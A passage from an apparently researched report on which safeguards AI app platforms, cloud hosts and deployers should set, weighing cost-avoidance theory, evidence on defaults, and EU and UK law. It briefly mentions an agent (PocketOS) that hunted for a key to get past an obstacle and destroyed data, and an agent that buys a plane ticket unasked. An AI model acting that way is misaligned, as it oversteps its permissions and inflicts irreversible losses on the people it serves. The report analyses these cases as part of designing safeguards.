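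The owner still has to know about the audit and run it. The shared token also works like PocketOS's key, because anyone who has it gets full control of the agent. OpenClaw tells users to keep separate installations for people who shouldn't share that level of access, which is sound advice but much more work than creating a second, weaker token.

### What a hosted platform can do that a free tool can't

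Within a week, Railway changed what a deletion command does for every customer, including those who never heard about PocketOS. It could see the request that caused the damage, and it had copies of the data. A company that hosts models can also watch for misuse and cut off an account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. With Ollama, there is no account to suspend, and SentinelOne notes that self-hosted models lack the central monitoring of hosted services.

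Some people run a model themselves because of this lack of monitoring. A clinic, for example, may not want another company to read its patients' questions. Others have different reasons, such as a hobbyist who may not want to pay for each question. Self-hosting also avoids the risk that one company's mistake will affect all its customers at once.

The developers of a free tool can choose its defaults and make new versions refuse dangerous settings, such as running without a login. But that check protects only people who install a version that has it, and a determined user can remove it because the code is open. A forgotten installation keeps its old settings and flaws for as long as the machine stays on.

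However, many self-hosted programs run on rented servers, and the companies renting them out have some of the control that the developers lack. Censys found at least 30% of the exposed OpenClaw installations on Alibaba's cloud, though it warns that its view of the internet may have inflated that share. A cloud company could block the usual Ollama and OpenClaw ports on new servers until the customer opens them. It also knows whom to email about existing servers, which outside researchers usually don't. For a computer in the club's office, the nearest equivalent is the router, which blocks outside connections until somebody follows a guide to allow them.

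## Which safeguards platforms should set: tests, objections and law

An OpenClaw project developer, a cloud company and the person who installed the program could each have kept an exposed agent off the open internet. Accident law has dealt for decades with the question of whose job it was to prevent a harm when several parties could have done so.

### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed an answer in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. According to the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider*, the core idea is that in some situations, whoever can prevent or remedy a harm most cheaply should pay to prevent it. Lawyers call this party the *cheapest cost avoider*. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* ranks Calabresi's book as the most important of the past fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of compensation for wrongs.

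Accidents cost something and so do precautions, so the aim is to keep the sum of the two low. If someone spends x on precautions, the chance of an accident is p(x) and the harm is h, then the expected total is

x + p(x)h

Spending more on precautions makes sense as long as each extra euro of x reduces the expected harm, p(x)h, by more than a euro. If two parties could reduce the chance of an accident equally well, the total of spending and expected harm is lower when the party that can do it for less takes the precautions. Making that party pay for accidents gives it a reason to act. Without that liability, the platform and a tennis club's secretary may both bear little of the harm if strangers download the club's membership list.

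Platforms often have the smaller x because, like the owners of the app generators, they can do the work once for thousands of deployers.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI give an example of a harm that four parties could have prevented. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the agent more reliable, the company running it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the ability to make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they make no strong recommendation about which.

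Calabresi's argument probably implies that the company running the agent should be liable, because it can protect all of its users by adding an approval step, which takes little programming. Making a model reliable enough to need no approval is a research problem. Users could protect themselves by never letting the agent buy anything, but they would lose much of its usefulness.

A standard objection is that the cheapest preventer is hard to identify. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Rizzo's view that courts cannot do so reliably because technology changes and it is uncertain what people could have foreseen. Rizzo would make people liable for the harm they cause without asking who could have avoided it more cheaply. Technological change complicates the choice for platforms too. Testing every new app's access rules would once have required a team of engineers, but an AI agent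 can now do much of it in minutes. However, a platform can revise a default within weeks, so it can correct a wrong choice about who should act more easily than courts can correct one in case law.

### How strongly defaults hold

The argument for safe defaults also depends on people keeping them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between people who had to opt in and people who had to opt out, with 73,675 participants. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the average rise was about 27 percentage points.

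Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. Selective publication doesn't seem to have inflated the average. A statistical correction for missing studies raised it to 0.80, although Jachimowicz and colleagues caution that their checks for this bias are less reliable when results vary so much. The study features they examined explained little of the variation. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, says these features reduced the unexplained variation by only 6.7% and points to defaults that failed in vaccination, organ donation and personal finance.

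The two Android defaults differed about as much, with developers overriding one in 0.8% of apps and the other in nearly half. A new default may therefore not have the average effect, especially since the researchers searched mainly for studies of health, environmental and consumer decisions. Even an average effect would leave a lot of harm. If 30% of apps with personal data would be private under an open default (an invented figure), a rise of 27 points would bring that to 57% and leave 43% open.

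Defaults had a stronger effect when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. This could also strengthen an unsafe default. When Grok's publishing screen preselects "Anyone with the link", a creator may reasonably take that as SpaceXAI's advice. A platform with a safe default could strengthen it by saying in one sentence why it recommends the setting.

### Five tests

Whether the platform is the cheapest preventer depends on the safeguard. These questions help to decide who should set it and how firmly:

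1. Can the deployer notice that the safeguard is missing? Nobody fixes a gap they can't see, however cheap the repair.
2. Does one setting suit nearly everyone? If it does, a platform will rarely be wrong when it chooses for customers it has never met.
3. Can the platform apply it without knowing the use? Asking every deployer about their plans takes time, and some will answer carelessly or lie.
4. Does the harm fall on third parties, or is it irreversible? A platform can let people gamble with their own money. The members whose phone numbers leak never agreed to the risk, and nobody can make a leaked number secret again.
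5. How costly is the safeguard for those who need an exception? Changing a default may take one click, while a fixed limit can end a legitimate project.

A platform should close a safety gap when deployers can't see it and the platform can close it without knowing what they are building. If the harm is serious and hardly anyone needs an exception, a fixed limit makes sense. If many people need one, a default that deployers can change is better, perhaps with a check before the riskiest exceptions are allowed. Deployers have to remain responsible for safeguards that depend on how the system is used, because only they know that.

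The choice between a default and a fixed limit can be put in numbers. Let m be the share of deployers who would otherwise make the mistake, k the share of those whom the safeguard protects, and h the harm from each mistake. Let q be the share of deployers who need an exception and e what it costs each of them. Leaving aside the platform's own costs, the gain per deployer is

mkh − qe

Invented figures can illustrate how a private default compares with a fixed limit that keeps every app private. Suppose one creator in ten would expose something by mistake, each exposure does €200 of harm, and the default prevents 60% of exposures. Nine creators in ten want a public app, and each spends 50 cents' worth of time changing the setting. The default's net benefit is 0.1 × 0.6 × €200 − 0.9 × €0.50, or €11.55 per creator. A fixed limit would prevent every exposure, but the nine in ten would lose their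 public apps. If each of those apps is worth €50, the result is €20 − €45, a net loss of €25 per creator.

A private default can therefore be worthwhile even when most people want the opposite setting, provided that changing it is cheap.

| Safeguard | Would the deployer notice it missing? | Does one setting suit nearly everyone? | Can the platform apply it without knowing the use? | Third-party or irreversible harm? | Cost of an exception | Verdict |
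|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private visibility | No | No, many apps are for the public | Yes | Often | One click | Default |
| Database access rules | No | Yes, if tables start closed | Yes, for the closed start | Yes | Writing a rule | Fixed limit on open tables without a rule; choosing the rule is the deployer's duty |
| Secret storage | No | Yes | Mostly | Often | Very few need one | Fixed limit |
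| Content filters | Sometimes | No, audiences differ | Yes, for a general filter | Yes | An application to the platform | Default, with a gate for turning it off |
| Spending caps | When the bill arrives | Yes, for a low starting cap | Yes | Seldom | Changing a number | Default |
| Deletion delays | After a loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few days' wait | Fixed limit |
| Pre-launch scans | No | Yes, for apps with personal data | Partly | Yes | Minutes, or longer after a false alarm | Gate |
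| Incident contact | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing | Fixed limit; answering is the deployer's duty |
| Testing with the real audience | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | Days or weeks | Deployer's duty |
| Choice of use | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | Possibly the whole project | Deployer's duty, with a gate for a few uses |

The fixed limit on databases only keeps strangers out of a table until someone writes a rule that lets them in. Microsoft imposed roughly this limit on Power Apps sites. A club can still decide whether its members may see each other's phone numbers.

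Secret storage means keeping passwords and private keys on a server, not in the code sent to every visitor's browser. A blanket ban on keys in page code would break Lovable's apps, because their Supabase key is meant to be in the browser. A platform can recognise its own private keys with certainty and those of well-known services by their format, but it will miss some passwords that creators type into the code, like those in the contractor's timesheet app on Grok.

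A deletion delay might work as a default setting if only people used the platform, but an agent holding the deployer's key can change any setting the key can change. The PocketOS agent went looking for a key when it met an obstacle. The delay therefore has to be impossible to skip with any key. Anyone who must erase data immediately could confirm it in person, through a step an agent can't complete.

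Spending caps mainly protect the deployer's money, and a platform can refund a bill but can't undo a leak. Caps matter more once strangers can run up the bill with a stolen key. A cap can also do harm, for example by taking a clinic's booking site offline on a busy morning, so deployers should be able to raise it easily and get a warning well before they reach it.

A scan should block publication only for failures that take little judgement to identify, such as one test member reading another's record. For anything doubtful, the platform can ask the deployer a plain question ("Should people without an account see this list?") and accept the answer.

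Outsiders discover many leaks and then struggle to reach anyone responsible, as UpGuard did in New York. Every platform already has an email address for each account, so it could put a "report a problem" link on each app and forward messages to the owner without revealing the address, though it can't make the owner read them.

Testing with the real audience is hard to standardise. Google Play's rule sets a number of testers and days, but a toy maker could meet it with twelve adult friends and learn little about how a five-year-old would respond to the toy. For products aimed at children, a model provider could still ask for evidence of suitable tests before it grants access, because a child can't judge the risk. This requirement would apply to few deployers, unlike the old review of every application built on GPT-3.

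### Objections to letting platforms decide

Safe defaults can take up experienced deployers' time, as Amazon's did when people had to rewrite working scripts. Little time is lost if the exception is well documented and a script can request it, since the expert writes the script once and then reuses it. Gates are harder on small builders. A ten-hour review is minor for a bank but might stop a two-person charity from launching. This is a good reason to automate gates, make them free, and require them only for apps that hold personal data or serve children.

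Safeguards can also give false reassurance, as Palmer said of Lovable's first scan. A deployer who sees a green tick may check less, which would be a behaviour effect of the safeguard itself. How often this happens is unknown. Safe settings that work in the background seem less likely to cause it than scans that show a pass. A scan's report should list what was not tested, for example, "We tested whether strangers can read your data, but not whether members can read each other's."

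People also override defaults, as many Android developers did. If many users switch a setting off, it is probably getting in their way. The platform can then find out what they were trying to do and offer a narrower exception, such as one for a single advertising library. It can also require more effort for riskier changes. For example, opening a table of medical records to the whole internet should require a person's confirmation, especially if an agent proposed it.

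The objection about power is harder to answer. A company that sets fixed limits and gates decides what other people may build, and its commercial interests can affect that decision. Apple's action against apps that build other apps, for example, also protected its commission. When one company chooses for everyone on its platform, its mistakes affect them all, as happened to the customers of the app generators. Calabresi's argument doesn't resolve this objection, because it compares the costs of accidents and precautions but leaves out the harm of giving one company control.

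A platform can leave more decisions to deployers by preferring defaults, which they can change, to fixed limits. Where it does set fixed limits or gates, it could publish its reasons and let deployers appeal. These steps do little for a developer who can reach customers only through one store.

### When the platform's own default is the hazard

A platform can also expose the data itself. In July 2026, SpaceXAI's tool for programmers uploaded users' folders to the company's cloud storage. Willison quotes a user who ran it in their home directory and saw it upload their photos and their SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

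SpaceXAI said it had retained data by default during the early beta, except for users with "zero data retention", and had respected the choice of anyone who turned uploading off. It switched default retention off for everyone on 12 July. After the outcry, Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had already uploaded, and the company published the tool's source code. Willison found remnants of the upload code in it, which appeared to be disabled. The published code didn't include its history, so outsiders couldn't trace how the feature had developed.

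This default fails nearly every test. Users had little reason to suspect that a coding tool would copy their photos, and few would want it to. The files could include other people's private information, and users can't verify that a company has deleted every copy. An opt-out does little for users who don't know about the upload. A safer design would send only the files needed for the task and ask before keeping any of them.

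SpaceXAI could clearly have prevented the problem at the lowest cost, so under Calabresi's argument it should have had the duty to do so, yet it acted only after people complained. A company with that duty may gain from neglecting it. User data can be valuable to an AI developer, though SpaceXAI hadn't explained why the tool collected entire folders. Publicity worked within days here because programmers could see the uploads. For less visible defaults, the pressure may have to come from the law.

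### Data protection law and the app's owner

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires privacy by default. Article 25 places the duty on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The club is the controller for its membership site. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) apply the duty to small organisations as well as multinationals.

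Under Article 25, a controller must not by default open personal data to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention", where the individual is the person the data describes. A secretary who deliberately makes the list public may still break this rule if the members had no opportunity to intervene before their numbers went online. Depending on the legal basis for using the data, that opportunity might be a request for consent or a privacy setting that members control.

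Article 25 doesn't directly bind software makers, and the GDPR says only that they "should be encouraged" to consider data protection. The EDPB tells controllers who use off-the-shelf software to assess its risks and switch off functions that have no legal basis or don't fit their purpose. The club secretary can hardly do that for database rules they have never heard of. The law thus gives the duty to the party that knows what the data is for, even though another party could often protect it most easily.

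An app builder that stores members' records for the club is probably a *processor*, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. Article 32 of the GDPR requires both processors and controllers to keep data appropriately secure. It is doubtful that this obliges the builder to keep every customer's table closed by default, because the builder could argue that access rules are the customer's instructions. That argument is weaker for data the builder collects for its own purposes. If SpaceXAI decided to retain the files of programmers in the EU, it was probably the controller of those files, and Article 25 would apply directly to its default.

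### Default passwords and the Cyber Resilience Act

The UK puts a similar duty on manufacturers. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has required makers of consumer devices that connect to a network to give each device a unique password or let the user choose one, so they can no longer ship thousands of cameras with the same default password, such as "admin". They must also publish a contact for reporting security problems and say how long they will provide security updates.

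These rules would normally cover a talking teddy bear that connects to the internet, but not an app builder used through a browser, because it isn't a device. If the same principle applied to app builders, it would forbid shared or blank administrator passwords on new apps, but it wouldn't restrict access to a database table that needs no password at all.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software as well as devices. Manufacturers must supply products with "a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Products must also control access, process no more data than they need and, where applicable, install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. Manufacturers must provide a contact address for reporting flaws.

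These duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For an app builder within the Act's scope, a secure default would presumably mean private apps and closed tables, though the Act names neither.

Most app builders may fall outside the EU Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows how the Commission interprets the Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that an app people download and install counts as a product, while a web application they use only through a browser doesn't, unless it supports a product's functions. That excludes Lovable's website and most of the sites people make with Lovable.

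DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) notes that other laws already cover pure online services, notably NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services and networks. NIS2 applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers. It mainly concerns how a company manages risks to its own systems and services, so it's unclear whether it governs the default settings of a customer's app.

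The answer changes if the club's system becomes a phone app. The European Union's text covers a database or online service that a mobile app needs, if the app's manufacturer developed it or had it developed. The Act could therefore cover a table behind an installed app but not the same table behind a website, although a stranger could read it just as easily in either case. If the table runs on Supabase, the Act may not cover the hosting service, because another company designed it, but it arguably covers the access rules that came with the app.

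The newcomer would probably be the manufacturer in such a case. According to Addleshaw Goddard, someone who assembles components into a new product and markets it under their own name is responsible for the whole product. A solo founder who sells an AI-built phone app would fit that description even if they can't read its code. The Act probably wouldn't cover a club that gives its members a free app, because it applies only to commercial supply.

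Coding tools that run on a programmer's own computer are more likely to be covered. SpaceXAI published the source code of Grok Build, but that wouldn't necessarily exempt the tool. Orrick notes that free software can still count as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other products or services. A free AI agent such as OpenClaw might be exempt from the main duties if nobody makes money from it in this way.

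### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between *providers* and *deployers*. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and supply it or put it into use under their own name. Deployers use an AI system professionally. For high-risk systems, providers have most of the duties, including risk management, technical documentation and checks before release. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and have competent people oversee the system.

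Under the EU AI Act, a deployer can become a provider by selling someone else's system under its own brand, modifying it substantially, or turning it to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Suppose a two-person recruitment agency asks an app builder for a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the agency would probably have a provider's duties even though it wrote no code. The company behind the app builder, which supplied a general tool, might have none of the high-risk duties.

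The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, of which only one had appeared by then. It gives this timetable:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
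| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Additional bans, and transparency rules for some older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI built into regulated products |

The recruitment agency therefore has almost a year before the high-risk duties apply. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, says the postponement doesn't cover transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. An app builder has to meet this duty for its own chat window. If the club's secretary builds a chatbot and publishes it under the club's name, the provider may well be the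 club, though it could be hard to tell if the platform supplied a nearly finished product.

The Act would do little about most leaks from AI-built apps. It regulates AI systems, and a membership site that an AI wrote usually runs without any AI. The builder that wrote the site is an AI system, but writing ordinary web apps isn't on the high-risk list, so the Act's security requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to the builder.
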